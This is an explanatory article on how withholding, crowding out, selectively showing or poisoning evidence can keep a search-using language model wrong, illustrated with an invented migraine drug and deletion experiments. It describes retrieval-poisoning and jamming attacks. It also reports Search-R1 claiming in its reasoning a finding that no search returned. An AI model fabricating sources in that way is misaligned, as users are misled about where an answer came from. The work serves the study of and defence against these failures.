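# Can a language model be kept from correcting itself by controlling what it is shown?

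## Where a model's answers come from, and where a correction can enter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the model's numerical parameters, or weights. The weights then stay the same until the developer trains the model again. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini connect such a model to a search engine and other tools, so it can use pages that did not exist when training ended. A factual answer can therefore come from two sources. One is parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its weights alone. The other is the context, which is the text available to the model when it answers, including the user's question, retrieved documents and tool results.

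Either source can be wrong, and the model will usually correct itself only if it sees correcting evidence, meaning information that would lead a sound reasoner to drop a false answer. Most of what enters the context reaches the model through other people. Someone who controls part of that route may be able to keep the model wrong without telling it anything false or damaging its ability to reason.

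### One question, followed from the user to the answer

For years doctors wrote that Ostrivane, an invented migraine tablet, was safe for daily use. Then the medicines regulator warned that taking it every day for more than three months can damage the liver. A user asks an assistant whether she can take Ostrivane daily for six months. The developer finished training the model before the warning came out, so the model would confidently answer yes from its parametric knowledge alone. The regulator's warning is the correcting evidence.

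Researchers estimate what a model already has in its weights by having it answer with no documents or tools, which is called closed-book answering. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that search the web, relies on the inference that retrieval cannot explain a correct answer given with every tool removed. The model in the Ostrivane case has nothing to correct it when it answers closed-book. Only the developer could have corrected it, by training it on later material.

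So the model has to search, but searching is often optional. OpenAI lets the model decide by default, according to the developer guide to its web search tool, though a developer can require a search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts or science fundamentals. In Ostrivane's case, the model would have to search to find out whether the drug's safety is an established fact or a changing one. Developers can use standing instructions to make searching more or less likely, and an employer can prevent it altogether. OpenAI warns that if an administrator has disabled search for a workspace, ChatGPT will not search even if the user asks it to.

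The query comes next. OpenAI explains in its help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, may send narrower ones after reading the first results, and may draw on saved memories about the user. A query such as "Ostrivane liver damage" would probably find the warning, but "Ostrivane daily dose benefits" might not. The user has some control over the query through her wording, and the model has more. *LiveBrowseComp* traces whether the key information in each query first appeared in a retrieved page or in the model's own reasoning. A model that already assumes the tablet is safe can use its searches to look for support.

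The query goes to a retriever, the software that scores stored pages or passages against it and returns the best matches in order. Many people have a hand in this step:

- Website authors choose what to publish and whether to let a search crawler in. OpenAI tells site owners that they must admit its crawler to be eligible for ChatGPT's results, and guarantees no placement even then.
- The search operator owns the index and the ranking.
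- The developer of an application can restrict the search. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked web domains.
- The supplier of the retriever can change what counts as a good match. *DisarmRAG*, a paper of 2025, concerns attacks on the retriever itself; *DisarmRAG* (2025) calls this "retriever-centric" poisoning.

If the regulator's site blocks the crawler or isn't on the developer's list, the model will not find the warning there. It may also see no sign that anything is missing. In Anthropic's tool, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error, so the model cannot tell from the result whether a warning was never issued or was taken down.

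Only some of the results then reach the context. OpenAI limits the web search context to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), even for models that could read more, and lets developers choose how much result text the model receives. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter the context, which reduces cost but adds another step that could remove a warning. Experiments tend to use far tighter limits. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) searched a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages but passed the model only the top three per query and allowed at most four queries, so the model could see no more than twelve passages. In such a system, the model would never see a warning that always ranked fourth, even if nobody had tampered with it.

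How often the model gets another chance to find a correction depends on the design. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for a question and places them in the context before the model answers. Microsoft describes a quick search mode that works this way, sending the user's question directly to the search tool and basing the answer on the top-ranked sources. A search agent is a model that decides what to search for, when to search again and when to answer. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent reasons about what information it still lacks, writes a query, receives passages into its context, and repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough. The agent can therefore follow a passing mention of liver tests to the regulator's notice, but it can also stop after the first page that answers the question.

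Sometimes a model gets its web results through another agent. In one of the systems in *SafeSearch* (2025), the question is broken into parts, worker agents search, a reflection step checks whether the results suffice, and a summarizer writes the final response. A worker in such a system can keep the liver warning from the next agent by dropping it from its results, just as a search operator can keep it from the worker.

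The last chance for a correction comes with the answer. The model can abstain by saying that it does not know. The user can open the citations, ask for a new search or supply the warning herself. Microsoft lets Copilot users see the exact query sent to the Bing search engine, Google returns Gemini's queries to developers along with the cited answer, and OpenAI offers developers a full list of the pages consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A careful person can use this information to catch a one-sided query or a weak source, but she still cannot see the pages that the retriever never returned.

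### Suppression of evidence, and how it differs from poisoning

Suppression of evidence is any act, whatever its motive, that keeps correcting evidence from reaching or influencing the model. An administrator who blocks a domain for good reasons, and blocks the regulator's notice with it, has still suppressed the notice. The Ostrivane case can illustrate each of suppression's three forms alongside poisoning, which readers easily confuse with them.

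| | What happens to the liver warning | What else the model finds | Anything false added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Someone deletes it from the collection | The same pages as before, minus the warning | No |
| Crowding out | It stays in the collection, below the results the model reads | Page after page on Ostrivane and daily use | Not necessarily |
| Selective showing | Someone leaves it out of a chosen set of documents | Accurate reports of fewer migraines, satisfied patients and normal liver tests after one month | No |
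| Poisoning | It may remain in full view | A forged notice in which the regulator appears to withdraw the warning | Yes |

Withholding removes the correcting evidence and adds nothing false. It is hard to do completely, because other pages may repeat the fact. To build their deleted-evidence condition, Yang and colleagues kept probing the retriever until no remaining passage mentioned the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* has a comparable condition, in which the researchers removed from the index every document that supported the answer but left the search tool running. The two papers disagree about what a good model should do next. Yang and colleagues think it should abstain because the evidence is gone, while *LiveBrowseComp* favors keeping a plausible answer from memory when the search finds nothing useful. In the Ostrivane case the model's memory misleads it, so abstaining looks better, but a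 model whose memory was correct would lose a right answer by abstaining.

Crowding out leaves the evidence in the collection but fills the results with other material, so the model does not reach the evidence. It requires much less control than withholding, because a person who can publish pages may manage it without access to the index. The filler can be true, false or irrelevant. When it consists of many copies of one false claim, as in some of Yang and colleagues' experimental conditions, it is both crowding out and poisoning, and an experimenter has to work out which of the two caused the damage.

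Selective showing presents only true statements, chosen or arranged to suggest a false conclusion. As with withholding, the warning is missing, but someone has also picked the remaining pages to support that conclusion. Anyone who gives a model documents can do this, including the user and other agents. Arrangement alone can be enough. If the liver warning is half a sentence under forty pages of good news, the model has received it but may still not change its answer.

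Poisoning means adding false or manipulative material to what a model reads or is trained on. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the narrower term "knowledge poisoning" for inserting malicious content into a corpus, file, graph or memory before the system retrieves from it. A poisoned model may well have both a genuine warning and a forged notice, and must then weigh them using dates, addresses and inconsistencies. If information is only withheld, with nothing false added, the model has no forgery to detect.

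Most of the research literature uses different categories. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on evidence into manipulation of its content, poisoning of the corpus that holds it, and manipulation of retrieval. Retrieval manipulation includes both documents that an attacker has crafted to rank highly and "jamming" documents, which make good evidence harder to get at or use. Jamming is another name for crowding out. The classification has no separate category for plain deletion or for the selection of true reports. This is understandable in a classification of attacks, because the people best placed to delete or select evidence are often the system's operators, developers or users.

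### What it means for the reasoning to be intact

Suppose the assistant tells the user that six months of Ostrivane is fine. The warning may never have reached the model, or the model may have had it in its context and failed to use it. In the second case, it would be a mistake to blame suppression. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separates these cases by sorting a system's errors according to whether the context held enough information to answer the question.

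A model's reasoning is intact if the same model answers the same question correctly once someone restores the evidence. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, came close to this across the whole *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) benchmark, answering 93.49% of questions correctly when the researchers gave it all the relevant documents and 14.58% when it had to find them through a keyword-based retriever. Small models can fail even with the evidence. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines 2,588 wrong answers from models that had been given the passage containing the answer, and most of those answers had no meaningful relation to it. If a model makes that kind of error even when it is shown a warning, removing the warning does not explain the error.

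A model can pass this test by copying a sentence from the restored page, so passing shows that it can use the evidence, but not that it reasons well in general. If the warning is placed directly in the context, the model only has to use it. If the warning is returned to the collection, the model must also find it by searching, and it may never do so even if it uses the page well when given it.

Two measures distinguish finding the correcting evidence from using it. Evidence reach is the share of runs in which the agent retrieved that evidence. Deference is the share of questions answered correctly on a clean collection for which the agent switches to a false answer once experimenters plant it there. If they plant "safe for daily use" and the agent changes its answer to match, the change counts towards deference, while retrieving the liver warning counts towards evidence reach. Deference cannot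 be measured when nobody has planted an answer, so researchers who only withhold evidence have to look at accuracy and abstention instead.

A single wrong answer may be an accident of one run, so it is not enough to show that a model holds a false belief. Here, a model "believes" something if it has a stable disposition to answer and act as if that thing were true. This use of the word does not imply anything about inner experience.

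### Correction from within and from outside

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to check it. What this can achieve depends on whether the check brings in new information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common three-stage procedure in which a model gives an initial response, a model produces feedback on it, and a model writes a refined response using that feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model does all three using only the information it had at the start. An external check is a signal from outside the model that can contradict its answer, such as a search result, the output of a program or the result from a proof checker.

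For Ostrivane, this distinction lets us predict much about whether the model can correct itself before we run any experiment. If the model misread "three months" as "three years" in a warning in its context, it could catch the mistake on a second reading. It could also correct itself if the warning was in its weights but the first attempt failed to recall it. But if the warning is in neither place, the model cannot learn about the liver by rereading, and it gains no new reason to change its mind. It might become more hesitant, which could lead it to abstain and give the user some protection.

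A fresh search could supply the warning if it takes a different route from the first. An external check is most useful when the person who controls the original evidence does not also control the check. If the second query goes to the same operator, through the same list of allowed domains and the same ranking, whoever kept the warning out the first time can do so again, and the model may get a second set of reassuring pages that looks like confirmation.

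## What theory says about reasoning from evidence that someone else chose

A reader who cannot search for evidence independently can still reason about how someone chose the evidence they are shown. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have found that this can protect the reader well against being misled, but only if the reader knows certain facts about the person choosing. A language model usually doesn't know those facts.

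The standard account of sound inference is Bayes' rule. A reader starts with a prior probability, which is how probable they consider a claim before seeing the new evidence. They then estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called likelihoods, determines how far the reader's belief should move.

### Three positive results out of ten

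Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5. Ten independent tests bear on it, and each comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A presenter shows three positive results, all of them genuine.

A trusting reader takes the three results as a random sample. Three random tests would all be positive with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 if the claim is true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is false. Since the prior was even, the reader's probability that the claim is true rises to 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%.

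An informed reader knows that the presenter had ten results and shows three positives whenever there are at least three. This reader therefore learns only that ten tests produced three or more positives. The probability of that is 0.998 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the probabilities of zero, one and two positives are 0.028, 0.121 and 0.233, which leaves 0.617 for three or more. The informed reader's belief in the claim is therefore 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.617), or about 62%.

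Both readers saw the same true results and did the arithmetic correctly. The trusting reader made a wrong assumption about the presenter, and would not discover it by studying the three results more carefully. This mistake is easy to exploit. A presenter with a false claim and ten tests to choose from can show three positive results 62% of the time, whereas three honestly sampled tests of the same claim would all be positive only 2.7% of the time.

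To reach 62%, the informed reader had to know how many results the presenter held and what rule the presenter used to pick from them. Changing either one changes the correct answer:

| What the presenter did | Chance of this display if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran three tests and showed them all | 0.343 | 0.027 | 93% |
| Ran either three or ten tests, with equal chance, and shows three positives whenever possible | 0.671 | 0.322 | 68% |
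| Ran ten tests and shows three positives whenever possible | 0.998 | 0.617 | 62% |
| Ran twenty tests and shows three positives whenever possible | over 0.999 | 0.965 | 51% |
| Ran ten tests and showed every positive | 0.009 | 0.267 | 3% |

The same three positive results can thus support anything from near certainty that the claim is true to near certainty that it is false. If they were picked from twenty tests, they provide almost no evidence.

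Some language models do seem fairly good at the trusting reader's task of weighing evidence as given. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play the court in criminal trials drawn from the records of London's Old Bailey. A fixed script showed each model the evidence over three rounds, with the items most favorable to the prosecution either first or last. Without any instruction on how to update, models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted their beliefs in the right direction as the evidence grew stronger, and the order affected them only partly. In trials where the items were roughly independent, the larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with the results of Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' beliefs less well. But the court eventually saw every item by design, so the experiment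 doesn't test whether a model would discount evidence on learning that someone had selected it.

### When silence counts against the sender

The 3% in the last row of the table comes from treating the absence of further results as evidence. If the presenter would have shown every positive, then showing only three means the other seven were negative, and hiding them gained the presenter nothing. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under the right conditions, this reasoning can make selective disclosure completely ineffective.

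Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers by keeping quiet. In his example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a claim such as "at least six", but may not lie. If the box held seven, the seller could get a better price by saying "at least seven", so a buyer who hears "at least six" can conclude that there are exactly six. By the same logic, buyers can conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box, because a seller with anything better would gain by speaking up. They can work this out without any past experience with the seller.

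Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is as unfavorable as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. If the buyer can take in only a limited number of items, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favorable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest item shown. The presenter who picks three results from ten is in a similar position to this salesman. Even a perfectly sceptical buyer cannot learn what was left out, though she avoids being fooled about its likely quality.

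That limit applies directly to a model that reads only a few passages per search. The main results depend on several further conditions:

- The sender's statements are true, or the receiver can check them at no cost.
- The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push her.
- The receiver knows the range of things the sender might have had to show.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the information, and so can tell when something is missing.

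Withholding and selective showing meet the truthfulness condition by definition, but the other conditions are much less certain to hold. A buyer knows that a seller wants a high price, but a model reading search results may not know who influenced them or why. If an administrator blocked the medicines regulator's site for an unrelated reason, nobody was trying to persuade the model of anything about Ostrivane.

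The model's ignorance of what exists is a bigger problem. An official who assesses new drugs may know that the maker had to run a six-month liver study, and so be suspicious of a file without one. A model that finished training before the regulator issued its warning doesn't know to expect the warning. It is like a buyer who can't see that the box has room for 100 apples. Milgrom's main result requires that the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." A model that gets an empty list of search results can't verify that nothing was left out.

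In the later paper *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller investigates a product and sometimes gets an inconclusive result, so he may honestly have nothing to report. He announces good news but keeps quiet about bad news. The buyer cannot tell whether his silence means bad news or an inconclusive result, so some information always stays hidden in equilibrium.

Suppose the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and let q be the chance that the investigation is inconclusive. After silence, the probability that the product is good is q / (1 + q). If one investigation in ten is inconclusive, this probability is 9%, so silence is strong evidence that the product is bad. If nine in ten are inconclusive, it is 47%, barely below the 50% the buyer started with.

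A model looking for a drug warning is usually nearer to the second situation. Most searches for a particular danger of a particular drug find nothing because nobody has ever reported it. A few find nothing because someone removed the report, and these look the same to the model. Copying the buyer's extreme scepticism would not help, because a model that treated every missing warning as a hidden one would advise against nearly every medicine.

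Grossman's paper suggests another protection when a statement is too expensive to check. A seller can offer a warranty against something the buyer will be able to observe later, such as a breakdown, and a seller who refuses to offer full cover reveals that his product is poor. The web pages a model reads rarely come with a comparable guarantee.

### A propagandist who never lies

Disclosure theory assumes the receiver is as sophisticated as possible. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) instead studies receivers who update correctly on each result they see but don't account for how it reached them. Its model is a computer simulation of what historians call the tobacco strategy, in which cigarette companies promoted genuine research that happened to suit them.

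In the simulation, scientists compare two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist who currently favors B tries it a fixed number of times, shares the outcome with neighboring scientists, and updates by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no experiments, but each listens to some of the scientists. They start with an average belief of 0.25 that B is better. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes the policymakers only those that happen to favor A.

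Nobody in this model fakes data or does bad science. Yet in a wide range of settings, the scientists converge on the truth while the propagandist makes the policymakers nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers learn slightly more slowly than the scientists but end up with accurate beliefs.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in the truth changes each round according to

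belief next round = Y_P × Y_S × belief now

where Y_S, the scientists' pull, is always above 1 and Y_P, the propagandist's pull, is always below 1. If the product of the two is below 1, more rounds of research make the policymakers more wrong. A long scientific debate, which can help scientists avoid settling too early on a mistake, may then harm everyone who depends on the propagandist's selection.

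The propagandist's influence depends on how many misleading results honest research produces. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time and each scientist tries it ten times. B will look worse than A by chance in about 26% of the studies, so twenty scientists testing B give the propagandist about five usable results per round. With 100 trials per study the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. In the simulations too, the propagandist does well when studies are small and the difference between the actions is slight, and can do almost nothing when studies are large enough.

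Having more scientists does not necessarily help. If each policymaker listens to a fixed number of them, a larger community gives the policymaker no more direct evidence but gives the propagandist more flukes to pass on. The same is probably true of a model that reads a fixed number of passages from a growing web. A bigger web contains more corrections, but also more true statements that someone could use to suggest a false conclusion.

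A propagandist can also run her own experiments and publish only those that support her position. Weatherall and colleagues found that she should always split her budget into the smallest studies possible. If she runs 1,000 trials of B as separate studies, she can publish about 450 real failures and none of the successes. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favor B, so she would have nothing to publish.

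Selecting evidence can slow learning even when the person selecting doesn't want to mislead anyone. In another version, the policymakers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by sharing one result for each side in every round. They still approach the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had shared two results at random. A developer might cause a similar delay by telling a search tool to return equal numbers of pages for and against a claim.

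These findings have limits. Weatherall and colleagues call their policymakers rational because the policymakers apply Bayes' rule to all the evidence available to them, but they apply it as the trusting reader does. A policymaker who knew the propagandist's rule could discount the evidence she sent. The policymakers can also count one study twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist, particularly against policymakers with many scientific contacts, but the overall pattern remained. The reported averages also leave out the runs, at most 10%, in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer. The simulation shows that selected truths can mislead a competent reasoner, and under which circumstances, but because it included no language model, it doesn't show how often they mislead an actual assistant.

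Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers consult more scientists, look for sources whose results are statistically odd, or adjust their updating to allow for filtered evidence. They are wary of adjusting the updating, because some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources have permanently polarized simulated communities. In the ten-test example the adjustment was safe because the reader knew the presenter's rule exactly. A reader who has to guess the rule may also discount honest evidence.

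### Obtaining a refutation, and using it

The policymakers in the simulation work only with the evidence that reaches them. A search agent can look for more, but it has to decide when to stop. *DRNOISE* (July 2026) is a benchmark paper on search agents that often adopted a planted false answer. It also analyzes both the search and the decision to stop mathematically.

The analysis concerns whether the agent has retrieved a refutation of a particular false answer, meaning a set of facts that together rule it out. A refutation might not establish the right answer. If a trade magazine names a supplier as having delivered every shipment on time, one record of a late delivery refutes that claim. To find out which supplier did deliver every shipment on time, the agent would need complete records for the other suppliers.

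Let r be the chance that the agent obtains a refutation before it answers. Let δ0 be the chance that it gives the false answer when it has not obtained one, and δ1 the chance that it gives the false answer even though it has. Every run belongs to one group or the other. Runs without a refutation make up a share 1 − r of the total and contribute (1 − r)δ0 false answers, while runs with a refutation contribute rδ1. Adding them gives the overall false-answer rate:

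d = (1 − r)δ0 + rδ1

Rewriting the equation as d = δ0 − r(δ0 − δ1) makes it easier to see that retrieving the evidence helps only as far as the agent behaves differently once it has it. With invented values of 0.9 for δ0 and 0.1 for δ1, an agent that finds the refutation in half of its runs gives the false answer in 50% of them, and one that finds it in 80% of runs gives the false answer in 26%. If δ1 were also 0.9, the agent would give the false answer in 90% of runs however often it found the refutation.

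The formula covers only the false answer chosen in advance, so an agent can avoid that answer and still be wrong. It also differs slightly from deference, which counts only the questions the agent got right on the clean collection.

Each form of suppression affects different terms. Withholding the evidence completely sets r to zero, so the false-answer rate is δ0, and only the agent's behavior without the evidence, such as abstaining, can protect the user. Crowding out the evidence lowers r, but not necessarily to zero. Selecting reassuring true reports may both lower r and raise δ0, because the agent misses the correction and finds new reasons for the false answer. If the agent receives the warning buried in good news, r may be high, and the damage will appear as a higher δ1.

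When r is zero, better reasoning cannot close the gap, and *DRNOISE* includes a short proof. Suppose two answers are both compatible with every fact the agent has retrieved. Any rule that uses only those facts gives the same answer whichever one is true, so it cannot be right in both cases. If the search results are identical, the agent cannot tell from them whether an Ostrivane warning was deleted or never issued. The proof does not cover knowledge in the agent's weights, which could still help.

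The second mathematical result concerns evidence that is available but takes several steps to assemble. Suppose an agent has seen a false claim and needs m further steps to refute it. Before each step there is a chance s that it stops and gives the false answer. It gets through every step with probability (1 − s)^m, so its false-answer rate is

1 − (1 − s)^m

With m = 3 and s = 0.2, the agent stops before the first step in 20% of runs, before the second in 16%, and before the third in 12.8%. In total, it stops early in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of runs. The agent makes no errors once it has the refutation, so δ1 is zero. When the collection doesn't contain the false claim, the agent answers every question correctly and never stops early, so testing it only on clean documents would not reveal the problem.

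A larger search budget would not help, because the failed runs ended when the agent stopped early. A lower chance of stopping would help, but to keep the false-answer rate at 5% over three steps, that chance could be no more than about 1.7% per step. If each search advances the agent only half the time and s is still 0.2, the false-answer rate approaches 70% even with an unlimited budget. But the calculation assumes that an agent that stops early always gives the false answer. If it abstained on half of those occasions, the 49% would fall to about 24% without any improvement in its searching.

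The stopping result shows that an agent with perfect clean accuracy can fail this badly, and the more general theorem gives an upper limit on the error rate for agents that meet certain conditions on stopping and progress. Neither result sets a minimum error rate for all agents, so these figures are not predictions, and many agents could do much better. The progress condition in the general theorem is that each continued search has some minimum chance of making progress, which fails if the evidence has been deleted or the agent never thinks of the right query.

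Theory cannot supply the values of r, δ0 and δ1 for a real system. They depend on the collection, the retriever, the agent's instructions and the person controlling the evidence, so a value measured under one arrangement may not hold under another. They are also hard to estimate from ordinary use, because the runs in which an agent finds a refutation may involve easier questions, and a low error rate in those runs might reflect the questions more than the evidence. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting r themselves. If they delete every copy of the correcting evidence, r is zero and the agent's rate of false answers gives δ0. If they place a full refutation in the context from the start, r is one and the rate of false answers gives δ1.

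## Experiments that delete the correcting evidence and add nothing false

After an experimenter deletes every copy of the correcting evidence, an agent can abstain, answer from what the model learned in training, or piece together an answer from the remaining documents. Abstaining avoids giving the user a false answer. The other two responses may give one, because what the model learned can be out of date, as in the Ostrivane case, and the remaining documents may only resemble the deleted one.

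Deletion experiments measure how often agents give each type of response. The share of wrong answers is an upper limit on δ0, the rate at which agents without a refutation give a particular false answer.

### Sorting answers by what the context contained

An earlier study, *Sufficient Context* (2024), used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the passages that came with questions from three public test sets held enough information for a plausible answer, without deleting anything from them. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. In Musique, a test set whose questions combine facts from several sources, 55% of the questions had insufficient passages.

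Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially if a question required several facts. But they still answered correctly in 35–62% of these cases. Memory explains only part of that, because many correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without the passages, and incomplete passages can still help a model narrow down a guess.

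This design cannot isolate the effect of withholding evidence, because questions with poor passages may be harder than questions with good ones, and "insufficient" covers contradictory and inconclusive passages as well as missing evidence. To control for difficulty, later experimenters asked the same question with and without its sources. They also gave the models a search tool, so a model could respond to a poor result by searching again. Wrong answers still outnumbered abstentions in these stricter tests, but some models abstained more often than they answered wrongly when the tool reported that a search had failed.

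### A failed search that looks like a successful one

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, used a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and a retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. They took 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Each agent attempted every question twice, once with the full collection and once after a filter had removed every passage from the articles that supplied the answer, about 30 in all, along with any other passage containing the answer's wording.

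After the researchers removed the source articles, 491 of 748 otherwise suitable Natural Questions items still had the answer's wording somewhere in the next fifty passages. They excluded these items, along with about half of the HotpotQA candidates. Deleting only the obvious source will therefore often leave the answer available in other passages, although a passage can contain the answer's wording without supporting it.

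For the questions that remained, the researchers checked all 266,969 passages that agents received after a deletion and found none containing an accepted answer, so any correct answer must have come from memory.

An agent had little sign that anything was missing. The retriever returns the five highest-scoring passages for any query, even if all the scores are low. If someone deletes the top passage, the retriever adds the next-best match. The agent still receives five passages in the usual format, often on roughly the right topic, and no error message. A search for Ostrivane and liver damage would return five pages about migraine tablets or liver disease even after the regulator's warning had been deleted.

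The table shows averages across the two question sets. The last column gives the results when the tool returned a failure notice instead of passages.

| Agent | Correct, sources in place | Correct, sources deleted | Wrong, sources deleted | Abstained, sources deleted | Abstained, sources deleted and notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 82% | 14% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 5% | 62% | 31% | 100% |
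| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 12% | 50% | 28% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52% | 32% | 41% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 51% | 1% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 39% | 4% | 96% | 0% | 1% |

The outcomes after deletion do not always add up to 100% because some runs, including about a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's, ended without an answer. A text-matching program scored the answers and marked some correct ones wrong because their wording was unexpected. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, but the comparisons between conditions should hold.

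Deleting the evidence eliminated nearly all of the small Qwen models' correct answers, and the models usually gave wrong answers in their place. Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage in the search results. Whoever decides which documents remain therefore has some influence over which mistake the model makes, even without writing anything false.

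### What a notice of failure changes

Chandradevan and colleagues then had the tool replace the passages with a short notice that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The agents' instructions did not mention that the tool could return such a notice. On questions with deleted sources, the average abstention rate across the two Qwen models and Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and the average rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. However, Haiku still abstained only 34% of the time on Natural Questions.

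The wording also affected how often the same three models abstained. They abstained 79.5% of the time when shown a bare code meaning "no result", and equally often when shown an empty list of results. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised abstention to 92.5%. A low-confidence warning above the usual passages barely helped, with 29.2% abstention. The models seem to have kept using whatever text they could see.

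An empty list, which Anthropic's search tool returns when nothing matches, can therefore be a useful signal, but a retriever that always returns something never provides one.

The notice was also unrealistically accurate, because the experimenters knew which questions had lost their sources, while a practical tool has to guess. When the researchers used a detector based on the pattern of ranking scores, Qwen3-8B received a notice on only 16% of the affected Natural Questions items and 37% of the affected HotpotQA items, and it abstained on about 26% of the affected items in each dataset. A stricter detector, which used a language model to check every passage, raised the notice rates to 61% and 71% but also sent false notices on more than a quarter of the answerable questions. No detector helps if the tool's operator is withholding the evidence, since the operator also controls whether a notice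 appears.

Search-R1 almost never abstained, even after the accurate notice. It is a small model whose developers trained it to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the right one, with no reward for "unknown" (the section on remedies covers training that does reward abstention). Notices did make it search more, from an average of 2.9 searches to 4.6 on Natural Questions. In 72% of its wrong runs after notices, its reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned, which would lead a user reading it to think the answer had a source. For example, after four notices in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true in *Hamlet*, but the model had retrieved nothing.

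Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also ignored the notice, but they did so by answering from memory. Their average abstention rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and a standing instruction to abstain without evidence had more effect than the notice. With the notice in place, they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on 43%, so slightly less than half of the answers they gave were correct, at least by the strict scoring. On Natural Questions, Sonnet went from 2.2 searches to 4.3 before answering, while Opus stayed at 2.3.

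Showing the agent only a notice comes closer to a pure absence of evidence than ordinary deletion does, because the agent has no near-miss passages to copy from. Sonnet and Opus did about as well in both conditions, answering 37% of questions correctly with irrelevant passages in view and 39% with only the notice. The leftover passages therefore probably did these two models little harm overall, and most of their errors seem to have come from memory.

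### Searching and doing worse than memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found a much more damaging effect with other models and harder questions. It used BrowseComp-Plus, which provides a labeled set of documents for each question, and built a search index without any of the documents that supported the answer. It then compared six models' scores when searching this index with their closed-book scores. The measure was pass@4, the percentage of questions a model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

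The average pass@4 fell from 26.1 closed-book to 6.2 with the blocked search. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5 to 2.3, and the two GLM models, which lost the least, dropped by 13.9 points. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0, although tools had raised its score by 28.5 points on the original BrowseComp questions, when the evidence was available.

The researchers attribute this to agents using search mainly to confirm their own guesses. They traced the key information in each query and found that, for every model, it came from the model's own reasoning in more than half of queries, rising above 60% in later rounds. After a failed search, agents often just rephrased the query.

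These habits could lead a model to abandon a right answer through fairly sensible reasoning. Suppose the model's candidate answer is a particular school, which is correct, but a search for that school finds no support. If the collection were complete, this would be evidence against the school, and moving on to another candidate would be reasonable. The mistake is treating the collection as complete. Someone who withholds documents can exploit this mistake to lower the model's confidence in a correct answer without presenting any argument against it.

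But the experiment does not isolate the effect of missing evidence. The researchers left irrelevant documents in the index, along with "hard negatives", which seem relevant but do not help answer the question. A model might have kept its answer if the search had returned nothing, but changed it because a hard negative suggested a plausible alternative. To separate these effects, researchers would need to run the same questions with an empty index or with only the irrelevant documents.

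The closed-book and search prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain and to commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. Agents that ran out of room or steps were then told to answer from the information they had gathered, but an agent whose searches had all failed would have had little to use. Some of the lost answers may therefore be guesses that the searching models could still have produced but withheld because of the instructions. The Kimi models used a different search prompt and lost about as much as the rest, so the exact wording of the default prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

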